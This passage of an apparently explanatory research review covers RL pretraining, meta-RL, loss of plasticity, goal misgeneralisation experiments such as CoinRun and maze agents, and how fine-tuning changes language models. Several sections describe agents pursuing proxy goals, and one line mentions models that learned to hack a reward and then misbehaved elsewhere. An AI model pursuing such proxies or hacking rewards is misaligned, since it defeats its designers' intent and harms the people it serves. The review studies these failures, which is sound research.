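where regret is the return it still falls short of the best policy, and the KL divergence measures how far it had to move from its starting point. An adversary who knows ρ picks the reward that makes this cost as high as possible, even when the agent adapts as well as it can. The theorem establishes that the best starting point against this adversary is the average state distribution of the skills, which the agent gets by picking a skill at random and following it.

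For a robot that can divide its time among three rooms in any way, the method finds three skills, one for staying in each room. Their average is a third of the time in each. The adversary's best move is to put a huge reward in one room, and the penalty then approaches log 3 ≈ 1.1. If the robot instead started with 80% of its time in one room and 10% in each of the others, the adversary would choose one of the less-visited rooms, and the penalty would be up to log 10 ≈ 2.3.

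This guarantee is narrow. It assumes that the agent can adapt directly in the space of state distributions, in one exact step, without collecting data or working out which weights to change. Eysenbach and colleagues themselves call this idealised. DIAYN's fine-tuning also starts from the single best skill, so the theorem doesn't explain those results. Preparing for the worst case also means preparing equally for a reward for delivering medicine and a reward for blocking the fire exit, so a maker who knows that the robot will make deliveries can do better.

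Some recent work trains a single policy as a good starting point, instead of separate skills. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, reward the policy for being in states where its actions have many possible results. In a deterministic grid world, this "empowerment" is the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach within a given number of steps. For one step, it is log 5 ≈ 1.6 on open floor (four moves and waiting) and log 2 ≈ 0.7 at the end of a corridor. Over 32 steps, the agent can reach almost every cell from anywhere, so the measure no longer distinguishes places. The researchers therefore combine many horizons, giving longer ones less weight. Pratticò and colleagues minimise the sum of the squared shares of time spent in each state. That sum is 1 for a robot that stays in one of four rooms and 4 × 0.25² = 0.25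 for one that divides its time equally among them. Both methods sped up later learning, but only on simple navigation tasks.

Schneider and colleagues write that RL has no established counterpart to the pretraining of vision and language models. Behavioural foundation models come closest. They learn from recorded movements without rewards and can then produce a policy for a new reward without further training. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a 2025 study improved on these initial policies by 10–40% after fine-tuning the internal code that selects the behaviour.

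### Learning with fixed weights

Meta-RL trains an agent on a great many tasks. Each episode consists of several attempts, called trials, at one task. The simulator resets the world after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory of earlier trials until the episode ends. RL then adjusts the agent's weights to increase the reward over the whole episode.

Suppose an episode has six trials, and a goal object stays behind the same one of two doors throughout. Each trial leaves time to open only one door. An agent without memory finds the object in 3 trials on average. An agent that remembers what was behind the first door it opened averages 5.5, because it has to guess only in the first trial. Training reinforces whatever produces the higher total, so it favours weights that make the network explore, remember and use what it found. Developers can then freeze the weights, and the agent will still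 learn where the object is in each new episode. The elimination policy in the clothing game works the same way.

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) writes such a policy as π_θ(a | o, C). The weights θ stay fixed, and the action a depends on the observation o and the context C, the record of earlier actions and results. The paper uses "in-context RL" for any agent that improves in this way, including networks trained to imitate the records of another algorithm's learning. Some physical robots adapt through the same mechanism.

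In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), a DeepMind team tested meta-RL at a large scale. Their agent, AdA, acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world of coloured cubes, spheres and pyramids. Each task combines a landscape, a goal such as "hold a black cube", and rules under which some objects turn into others. The simulator may hide the rules from the agent. In one task, the world starts without a black cube. Bringing the right pair of objects together creates one, but bringing the wrong pair together destroys objects the agent needs. The landscapes, goals and rules can be combined into more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, from which the team sampled a pool of 25 billion for training.

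Most tasks drawn at random are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. The training program therefore kept an archive of 1,000 tasks on which the agent still predicted its own future reward poorly in the last trial, and trained only on those. As the agent improved, harder tasks replaced easier ones. For memory, AdA uses a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It can look back over about 1,800 time steps, or six of the longest trials. Training took about five weeks on 64 of Google's AI chips.

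The team then froze the weights and tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks. They gave it 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 or 13 trials and scored only the last one, as a fraction of the reward that AdA earned after extra training on the test tasks. With more trials, the score rose on over 80% of the tasks, and the largest gain came from the second trial. On the task with the black cube, AdA first tried out combinations, then collected the right objects more and more directly, and after eight trials came close to the score of the version with extra training. On the first trial, AdA matched an agent trained only on single trials, so training it to adapt had not made its first attempts worse.

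For comparison, 100 people practised on 23 tasks and then played 30 others that the team had designed by hand. Their median score and AdA's rose at a similar rate. The scores themselves are harder to compare because the human players complained of lag.

Further experiments showed which design choices mattered. An agent with a simple recurrent memory hardly adapted. Choosing the training tasks worked much better than drawing them at random, and a pool of 25 billion tasks gave better results than one of 200 million. Agents trained on at most six trials stopped improving after 13, but agents trained on up to 24 trials with a longer memory kept improving for more than half an hour. Unexpectedly, AdA scored the same on the first trial whether one trial or eight lay ahead, even though it receives the number of remaining trials as an input. An ideal learner might give up some early reward to explore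 when it has time to benefit. Either this trade-off isn't worthwhile in XLand or the training didn't teach AdA to make it.

### How new the test tasks were

Software checked that none of the 1,000 test games had occurred in training, but the same generator produced both sets. The hand-designed tasks also used objects and rules familiar from training. One required the agent to use a third object to push two others together, because the agent would destroy them by touching them. People could do this, but AdA couldn't, even after watching a person succeed. Using a tool in this way is extremely rare in XLand, but a real setting such as a hospital differs from XLand much more than this task did.

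*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that when test tasks differ drastically from the training tasks, memorisation can't explain an agent's improvement across trials, and the only plausible explanation is a learning process inside the network. AdA's results do rule out plain memorisation, but the learning process could be narrow. A network that has learned to work out which of XLand's possible rules apply would improve from trial to trial just as a general learner would, but it would fail if the world followed some other kind of rule.

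*Scaling to Adapt* (2026) found something similar in a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions. Each grid world used in training had one special rule of movement, and each test world combined two of these rules. The frozen model predicted the next state correctly 31.6% of the time with no examples from the new world, and 69.3% of the time with 256 examples in its context. *Scaling to Adapt* also tested the model on a type of rule that was absent from training, a gate that blocks horizontal movement. Overall accuracy still rose with more context, but it fell in the cases where the gate should have stopped the agent, because the model often predicted that the agent would pass through. A robot that planned with this model would often drive into the gate, and its developers could not detect the problem from average accuracy alone.

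High scores in XLand also don't show that an agent will have the right goal. AdA receives an encoded description of the goal and its latest reward at every step, in both training and testing, so the scores measure how well it works out how to reach a stated goal. A hospital robot may get no such signal when it goes wrong. Researchers have to test that case separately, in experiments on agents that pursue the wrong goal.

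XLand's rules include dead ends that can make a task impossible to complete, so training discourages reckless combinations of objects to some extent. But a ruined trial wastes at most 40 seconds, and the environment then resets with everything intact. The best policy will therefore often be to try something and see what happens, which could be dangerous for a robot in front of an unmarked button. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that research has overlooked the safety of this kind of generalisation to unfamiliar tasks.

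The test tasks also stayed the same throughout an episode. If the object has been behind the left door for ten trials and someone then moves it behind the right one, the agent's context contains ten pieces of evidence for the wrong door. Run and Ding argue that scores on new tasks therefore can't show whether an agent copes with change while it is working. They propose measuring how quickly performance recovers after a change, and whether the agent can reuse old experience when earlier conditions return. Those measurements matter more than the initial score for a robot that keeps one map for months.

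### When the weights keep changing

An agent that updates its weights can store more than its context holds, but the updates can also overwrite earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Experiments on language models measure this in large networks. Pratticò and colleagues deliberately produced it on a small scale by training an agent's model of a building on only its latest batch of experience. The model lost rooms the agent had explored earlier, and the agent kept alternating between reaching new rooms and rediscovering old ones. Mixing stored experience into the training makes the forgetting less abrupt, but they expect it to return eventually because storage is limited.

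Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, studied a different failure, in which a network loses the ability to learn anything new. They gave an image classifier thousands of small, about equally hard tasks in a row, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. The network classified up to 88% of new images correctly on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as, or worse than, a linear network, which has no hidden layers.

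They then tested the RL algorithm PPO on a simulated ant that had to walk forwards. Every two million steps they changed the friction of the floor, much as a robot might move from concrete to wax. PPO did well until the first change and then kept getting worse. In a second experiment, the friction stayed constant for 50 million steps. The ant improved for about three million steps, and then its performance collapsed. After 20 million steps it failed in every run. Since the environment had not changed, the whole decline came from continued learning and belongs in the second bracket.

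Most units in these networks had become dormant, almost never producing any output, and the weights had grown steadily. The group's remedy, continual backpropagation, estimates how much each unit contributes by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights. It occasionally replaces the least useful unit with a new one. The new unit's incoming weights are random and its outgoing weights are zero, so at first it has no effect on the rest of the network. In one experiment, a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 10⁻⁵ per update received a new unit about every 200 updates. Combined with a slight penalty on large weights, continual backpropagation kept the ant on the constant floor improving for all 50 million steps.

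Loss of plasticity could also make faults harder to correct. If a robot that learns on the job picks up a bad habit, its maker will probably try to train the habit away, but a network that has stopped learning may not respond. The maker would then have to start again with a new network. It is unclear how soon this could happen in practice, because the networks in these experiments were small and Dohare and colleagues say that the loss may not occur at all over a small number of tasks. A robot retrained twice a year may never have the problem, but one that trains every night is much closer to the experimental conditions.

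## Simulation experiments on agents that pursue the wrong goal

AdA received a description of its goal at every step. Most RL agents get only a reward, and only during training, so they can finish training with a different goal from the one their designers intended.

A robot in an unfamiliar hospital may have a capability failure, such as getting stuck at a fire door or driving in circles, because its skills don't work there. In goal misgeneralisation, the robot's skills work but serve the wrong goal, as with the robot that scans the tag and keeps the medicine. Scanning the tag is a proxy, something that was correlated with reward in training but isn't what the designers wanted. A capable robot with the wrong goal can use everything it has learned to bring about a bad result, whereas an incapable robot can only cause accidents.

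### Telling the two failures apart

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues turned this distinction into a measurement. They compare two explanations of a route τ. Either it comes from an agent heading for some goal, or it comes from a "device", a fixed table of reactions to whatever is directly ahead:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

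The sums run over all candidate goals R and devices d, and η is the prior probability of each. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is larger than p_device on average.

The experiment used a 20 by 20 grid in which every accessible square was a candidate goal. A script generated four kinds of route. A lower value of −log p means the explanation makes the route more probable.

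| Route | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| At random until it meets a memorised path | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

An agent that heads for the old position looks just as goal-directed as one that heads for the real goal, while an agent that moves randomly does not. The measurement therefore separates goal misgeneralisation from capability failure, but only for scripted routes on a small grid. The sums become intractable in larger environments, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition leaves "low reward" unspecified. Langosco's team used a simpler rule for video games. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a capability failure,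 and one that reaches the end of the level without the coin has misgeneralised its goal.

### Coins and keys

In the platform game CoinRun, an agent starts on the left, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns its only reward, 10 points, for reaching a coin. Researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the far right, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still ran and jumped competently to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

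It is hard to measure whether an agent is pursuing the coin, because the coin often lies on its path anyway. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 test levels. Their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that moves right and jumps at random. The trained agent's small advantage could come entirely from surviving longer.

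Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agents go for it much more reliably, and doing so in more levels helped further.

The coin also always lay next to a wall, so the agent's original behaviour fits a second proxy, reaching the wall, as well as "going right". To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. Their training algorithm, PPO, also trains a "critic", which estimates future reward and guides the training of the policy. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall and hardly depended on whether a coin was visible. So the policy had learned to go right even though the critic had learned to value the wall. Even a critic that valued the coin correctly might therefore not produce a policy that seeks it.

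In CoinRun the proxy matched the reward perfectly during training, but the keys-and-chests task shows that an agent can also learn the wrong goal when the match is imperfect. The agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses one key to open each chest. Only chests earn reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the number of keys limited the reward and it was useful to collect them all. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to reach the pictures of its own keys in the corner of the screen.

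### What earlier training leaves behind

These agents were trained in a single stage, but many current systems go through several. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studies how the stages combine. Its agents move through random mazes of 8 by 8 cells to find an object with a particular colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). They receive a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step.

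The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 possible goals for three million steps. They then copied each agent eight times and trained every copy for another three million steps on a different red or black goal, which gave 96 two-stage agents. They trained another 190 agents in a maze with a second object that gave no reward.

In the tests, each maze contained two objects. With a new colour and two new shapes added, there were 24 objects and therefore 276 possible pairs, each of which served as a test environment. Every agent made 100 runs in each. Brown and Young gave each object a score V for each agent, much like a chess rating, so that

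P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in each remaining pair. Leaving out near-ties, 89.73% of the predictions were right. Training had not taught the agents how to choose between most of these objects, so their choices could have been erratic or circular. For example, an agent could have preferred a red cross to a blue ring, the ring to a black plus, and the plus to the red cross, which no set of scores can represent.

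The scores also show which features of a goal carried over to other objects. The agent trained on a red cross mostly sought crosses of any colour, while the agent trained on a red diamond mostly sought red objects. Black, the colour of the walls, carried over least. On average shape mattered more than colour, but this doesn't always hold. When Langosco's team trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

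Agents kept their preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although the second stage had rewarded neither. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage increased the agent's preference for that feature much more than its preference for the new one. For example, training on a red cross after a red diamond mainly made the agent value red more, and it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. The order of the stages could therefore change the final preferences a good deal in such cases, but Brown and Young saw no strong order effect when the goals had nothing in common.

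If robots behave similarly, retraining the warehouse robot in a hospital could strengthen its wrong goal. Successful deliveries in both places involve scanning a tag, so scanning would gain value again, and getting the medicine off the tray might gain little.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from only its list of training goals. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates training on those.

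1. Describe each object by a list φ of ten zeros and ones, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for "red" and a 1 for "cross".
2. Give the simulated agent ten numbers w, which all start at the same value w₀. The value of an object is V = φ · Sw. The matrix S is the same for all agents. It sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much of that value spills over to other features.
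3. Turn values into choices. With objects a and b in the maze, the agent reaches a with probability e^(V_a) / (e^(V_a) + e^(V_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.
4. Simulate a training stage. With only the goal in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability p = e^V / (e^V + 1). Change w in 100 small steps that increase p + τh(p), where h(p) is the entropy of the outcome. The entropy term keeps p from approaching 1.
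5. For a second stage, repeat step 4 with the new goal, starting from the w that the first stage produced.
6. Compare the predicted choices with those of the real agents, and adjust S, τ and w₀ to reduce the KL divergence between them. Together these are 57 numbers, fitted once for all 298 agents.

When a stage has no second object, step 4 settles at V = 1/τ. The stage has then moved w to the nearest point at which the goal has that value:

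w_new = w + Sᵀφ · (1/τ − V) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²

The fitted τ is 0.698, so the goal ends up with a value of 1.43, and the simulated agent reaches it about 81% of the time. The table below applies the formula to four training histories, using the fitted S and setting w₀ to 0 to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Training | Value of "red" | Value of "cross" | Value of "diamond" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
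| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

After training on the red diamond, a red cross is already worth 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60, because it is red. The second stage has to add only 0.83, and a third of that goes to "red", so "cross" ends at 0.36 instead of 0.97. Training on the red cross leaves the value of "diamond" nearly unchanged. If the red cross comes first, "cross" ends at 0.82. The formula reproduces the persistence, the blocking and the order effect.

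The full method's prediction error (KL divergence) averaged 0.151 across all agents, compared with 0.368 for assigning equal probability to every outcome and 0.204 for a version that used only the last training stage. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method, at 0.153, so order has an effect but explains little of the overall variation. In the most convincing test, the method was fitted only to one-stage agents and then predicted the two-stage agents with an error of 0.185, about half that of equal probabilities.

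However, the method picked the preferred object in only 79% of pairs, even on the data used to fit it. This figure excludes runs in which the agent reached neither object. The method also assumes that the values of features can be added together, which works for coloured shapes but not for a goal like "deliver the medicine unless the patient is asleep". Brown and Young tested one kind of network and one algorithm, and trained each agent with a single random seed.

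### Choosing levels by regret

The 2% result in CoinRun suggests training on levels that separate the goal from the proxy, but the designers may not know what the proxy is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested the adversary from their theorem, which searches for levels with high regret, meaning that the agent's return falls far short of the best possible return.

Suppose reaching the cheese in a maze earns 1. The cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training levels and elsewhere in the remaining share, α = 1%. A policy that always goes to the corner and never comes across the cheese elsewhere has an average return of

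0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

The best policy averages 1, so training can stop at the corner policy, just as it could stop at scanning tags when almost every warehouse had a conveyor.

The corner policy has a regret of 0 when the cheese is in the corner and 1 when it isn't. If the adversary chooses only levels with a regret of 1, the average regret of following the proxy rises from 0.01 to 1. Even if only half of its levels have the cheese elsewhere, the average is 0.5, which is large enough to affect training. Once the policy goes for the cheese, the regret in those levels disappears, and the adversary searches for other levels where the policy still has regret.

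Minimax regret training is meant to find the policy with the lowest maximum regret. If that maximum is 0.02, the average regret can't exceed 0.02 on any mixture of levels, including the one the agent meets after release. The guarantee covers only levels the adversary could have chosen, and it assumes the agent can see everything relevant about the level. In the example of the two hospitals with the unmarked button, some regret is unavoidable, which weakens the guarantee.

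In practice, the adversary is a program that stores 4,096 levels. It samples new levels, estimates the policy's regret in each and keeps those with the highest estimates, and the agent trains only on stored levels. This approach is called unsupervised environment design. At α = 1%, a batch of 256 new levels contains two or three with the cheese elsewhere, and these rank highest by estimated regret. A more advanced version, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, so that one useful level produces many similar ones.

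Choosing levels with high regret works better than choosing levels with low returns. When the adversary chose the levels with the lowest return, walls cut off the cheese in about 80% of the mazes it stored, and no policy can learn anything from those mazes.

With ordinary random sampling, agents in the corner maze kept going to the corner unless at least about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. All versions of the regret method solved the problem when only 1% did. When ACCEL had the exact regret, it worked in all three test environments at every positive share of these levels tested, down to one in 100,000. Longer training with random sampling did not close the gap in a related maze with the cheese on a dish, where 1.5 billion steps improved performance on rare levels less than most of the regret methods did in 200 million.

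Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible return, which the researchers could compute only because the mazes were small. The practical estimate instead uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. This estimate failed in their keys-and-chests task. If the agent opens one of a level's three chests and has never opened more, the estimated regret is 0 when the real regret is two chests. The adversary then passes over levels where real regret is high, and ACCEL did worse than random sampling.

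The method also needs a way to reach the informative levels. It failed when they were extremely rare, and at α = 0 it worked only if ACCEL's random changes could move the cheese out of the corner. And it relies on the programmed reward being correct in unusual levels. If the robot is rewarded for scanning the tag, it has zero regret even when it scans the tag and keeps the medicine, so the adversary isn't rewarded for choosing the wards where this happens.

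Armstrong and colleagues studied the case where no training level distinguishes the intended goal from the wrong one, using a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI. Their CoinRun agent explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, without receiving any reward. The algorithm compared images from these levels with those from training and proposed two possible rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at two pictures. After further training with the coin reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels. An agent that pursued the average of both rewards, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%. The method is a real improvement in a game with two obvious candidate rewards, but a setting such as a hospital might have dozens.

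### Whether the agent really has a goal

Some researchers would reject the description of an agent as pursuing the wrong goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits a system. In a maze without cheese, for example, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse wandering at random is pursuing cheese optimally. The measure they criticise, from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), gives such a mouse a score of 0. But they also ask how finely to describe a goal, which that score doesn't settle. The mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger.

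The agent-and-device definition is open to this objection by design. According to *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), the definition explicitly rests on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". On this view, there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only about how well that description fits it.

For safety, though, the description needs to predict behaviour. "Goes right" and "goes to the wall" fitted the CoinRun agent equally well until the test with the permeable wall distinguished between them. Brown and Young's scores predicted choices that weren't used to fit them. Descriptions that pass such tests capture a real regularity in the agent, even if an observer chose the vocabulary. Minimax regret training doesn't need a description of the agent's goal, since it uses only returns.

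In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the network of one of the agents that Langosco's team had trained with the cheese near the top right corner. Eleven of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze, the agent's most likely move at a fork changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11% if it was in the same place. Setting a single one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent towards the corresponding spot. So something in the network works like a target, and the researchers could partly redirect the agent by changing it.

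In the same experiment, the agent seems to have had at least two goals and to have switched between them depending on what was nearby. In 5,000 mazes where it had to choose at a fork, it went to the cheese about 71% of the time. Three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. Testing the agent in only a few mazes could easily have revealed just one of its goals.

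### From mazes to large models

It would be a mistake to apply any of these thresholds to a language model, because all these agents were small networks that learned from scratch in simple games. A large model has already learned a good deal about what coins and medicines are for, which may make the intended goal easier to learn than the proxy. The thresholds differ even between games, as varying 2% of the levels was enough in CoinRun but not in the corner maze. In the maze with the dish, the agent's tendency to go for the dish depended on how the input encoded the dish's position. The researchers had encoded it six times, and when they encoded it only once, even random sampling was fairly robust.

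A network of any size faces this ambiguity, because it cannot distinguish between rewards that agree throughout training. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes an agent that learns from always-correct labels to judge whether code is correct. It may learn to predict the correct label or to predict what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only on code written to fool the engineer. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) collected examples from several areas of deep learning, so the problem is not limited to mazes.

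Greater ability does not necessarily help either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of the world and a learned reward. If the learned reward is systematically wrong, a better model of the world makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. For example, a delivery robot with a better map would reach the tag sooner.

These arguments show that goal misgeneralisation can happen in large models, but not how often it does. The persistence of early goals may be the maze result that matters most for large models, because they are also trained in several stages. Retraining a language model on a new task tests this much more directly than the maze experiments do. In some of these retraining experiments, models that learned to hack a reward went on to misbehave in unrelated ways.

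## Experiments on language models retrained for new tasks

Once a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They or their customers may then train it again for a particular job, such as writing code or answering medical questions. This retraining should make the model better at the job without changing its other behavior. Researchers can check this by running the same tests before and after retraining, which isolates the effect of changing the weights.

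### Labels and checked rewards

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies an answer y* for each prompt x, and training minimises −log π(y* | x), which makes that exact answer more probable. In RL with a checked reward, the model writes its own answers and a program checks them, for example by running the code or comparing the final number with the correct one.

Many of the experiments below use an RL algorithm called GRPO. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each one an "advantage":

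A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If all eight answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from the prompt, so developers often start with a little supervised fine-tuning.

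### The dispute about generalisation

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, the model had to combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In the navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and then had to use "left" and "right". The model was a version of Llama with 11 billion weights. The table gives the percentage of card games solved, or of single navigation steps correct, under the changed rule.

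| Task | Before | After RL | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

RL outperformed SFT in every comparison, mostly because SFT lowered scores so much. In the text version of the card game, RL raised the score by 3.5 points, while SFT lowered it by 8.1.

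Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, attribute that damage to the training data. Every training prompt stated the same rule, so the model could get every answer right without using it. They tested this idea with Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. After SFT on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", a Qwen model with 7 billion weights solved 98% of ordinary puzzles, but none when the prompt told it to use numbers instead. When they scored its answers to the number prompts by the original word commands, it succeeded 93% of the time. It could still solve the puzzles but was not following the new instruction.

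Their remedy was to vary the rule from prompt to prompt and to train on worked reasoning instead of bare answers. These are the success rates of the Qwen model, in per cent:

| Training | Sokoban, numbered commands | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Card game, 11, 12 and 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, bare answers | 0 | 19 | 6 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 89 | 9 | 7 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 80 | 28 | 86 |
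| SFT, both | 98 | 40 | 89 |
| RL after brief SFT | 69 | 10 | 80 |

Varied prompts fixed the problem with renamed commands but hardly helped on the card test that Chu and colleagues had used, where nearly all the improvement came from worked reasoning. Combining the two beat RL on almost every test, though a Llama model did better with RL on the five-card version of the game (37% against 23%).

The worked reasoning came from another model that had itself been trained with RL on the same tasks. Lin and colleagues sampled 16 of its answers to each prompt and kept the correct ones. Their result is therefore weaker evidence against RL than it seems, and shows that SFT can pass on a general method that another model has already found. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also focuses on the data, and proposes filtering it to close the gap between SFT and RL in models that handle both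 images and text.

Another reply is that Chu and colleagues let SFT run for too long. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) saved the model at many points during SFT on the card game. Success under the changed rule peaked early and then declined, while the model kept improving under the training rule. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, an earlier paper by an overlapping team (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025), reports that Llama's success under the changed rule was 17.52% at its peak, 8.97% at the end of SFT and 15.38% after RL. On this account, RL mostly restores the ability that the model lost in the later part of SFT.

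In the main experiment, RL helped only when the model already solved roughly 40% to 80% of games under the training rule. Outside that range, nearly all answers earn the same reward, so the algorithm has few differences in reward to learn from.

The pattern also appeared in ordinary mathematical training. A 7-billion-weight Qwen model averaged 55.3 on six unrelated tests at its peak, 51.1 after further SFT and 54.6 after RL, which recovered 85% of the drop. In a 3-billion-weight model, RL recovered only 36%. The larger model did better after RL than at the peak on two of the six tests. Early stopping is difficult because the training loss doesn't show when the model has reached its peak. A developer can find the peak only by testing the model on the changed rule, which requires knowing in advance what might change.

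### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, tested how much models lose when they learn a new task. They trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools, and a robot model to pick up a can in simulation. They tried dozens of settings each for SFT and RL, then compared models that had learned the new task equally well. The RL models scored nearly the same as before on unrelated tests, while the SFT models scored much lower, with the largest drop after training on mathematics.

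Their explanation uses the KL divergence between the old and new models' answers. For two probability distributions P and Q, it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y))

Suppose a model answers "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" 80% of the time and "four" 20% of the time. After SFT on the answers of a teacher who likes words, the figures are 10% and 90%. Then

KL(old ‖ new) = 0.8 log(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.66 − 0.30 = 1.36

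The model's answers were correct both before and after training, but its probabilities changed considerably. RL would have given both answers the same reward and left the probabilities unchanged, so the divergence would have been 0. KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions, and KL(new ‖ old) is about 1.15 here.

Suppose the old model is wrong half the time, outputs "4" 40% of the time and outputs "four" 10% of the time. There are many ways for a new model to always be right. If it keeps the old 4-to-1 ratio between the two correct answers, KL(new ‖ old) is log 2 ≈ 0.69. If it always outputs "four", KL(new ‖ old) is log 10 ≈ 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends up at the always-correct policy closest to where it started. RL reweights answers sampled from the model itself, and nothing in the reward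 favours a more distant correct policy. SFT instead trains the model to match the labels, even if they are far from the answers it would usually give.

To test whether this distance predicts forgetting, they trained a small network to recognise clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to a picture of an even digit, so many different labellings were equally good. The divergence KL(old ‖ new), measured only on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. The size of the change in the weights explained 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

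Two further experiments provide stronger evidence than a correlation alone. In the first, the group used SFT to train the network on the correct labelling closest to the old network, and it forgot even less than with RL. The second compared four algorithms on the science questions to test whether RL's advantage comes from learning from wrong answers. It comes instead from training on the model's own answers. An algorithm that trained only on the model's own correct answers did about as well as GRPO, while one that used wrong answers from another model did about as badly as SFT.

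However, the theorem concerns KL(new ‖ old), while the best predictor was KL(old ‖ new). In the small network, KL(new ‖ old) did nearly as well, at 93%. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know why a large divergence on one task disrupts others, or whether the rule holds for the largest models.

### How a correct answer can do harm

One possible mechanism is that the model learns the teacher's phrasing along with the answer. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, study this in a much simpler system, a linear classifier with two possible meanings and several ways to express each. The classifier adds a score for each expression's meaning to a score for its style, then outputs the expression with the highest total.

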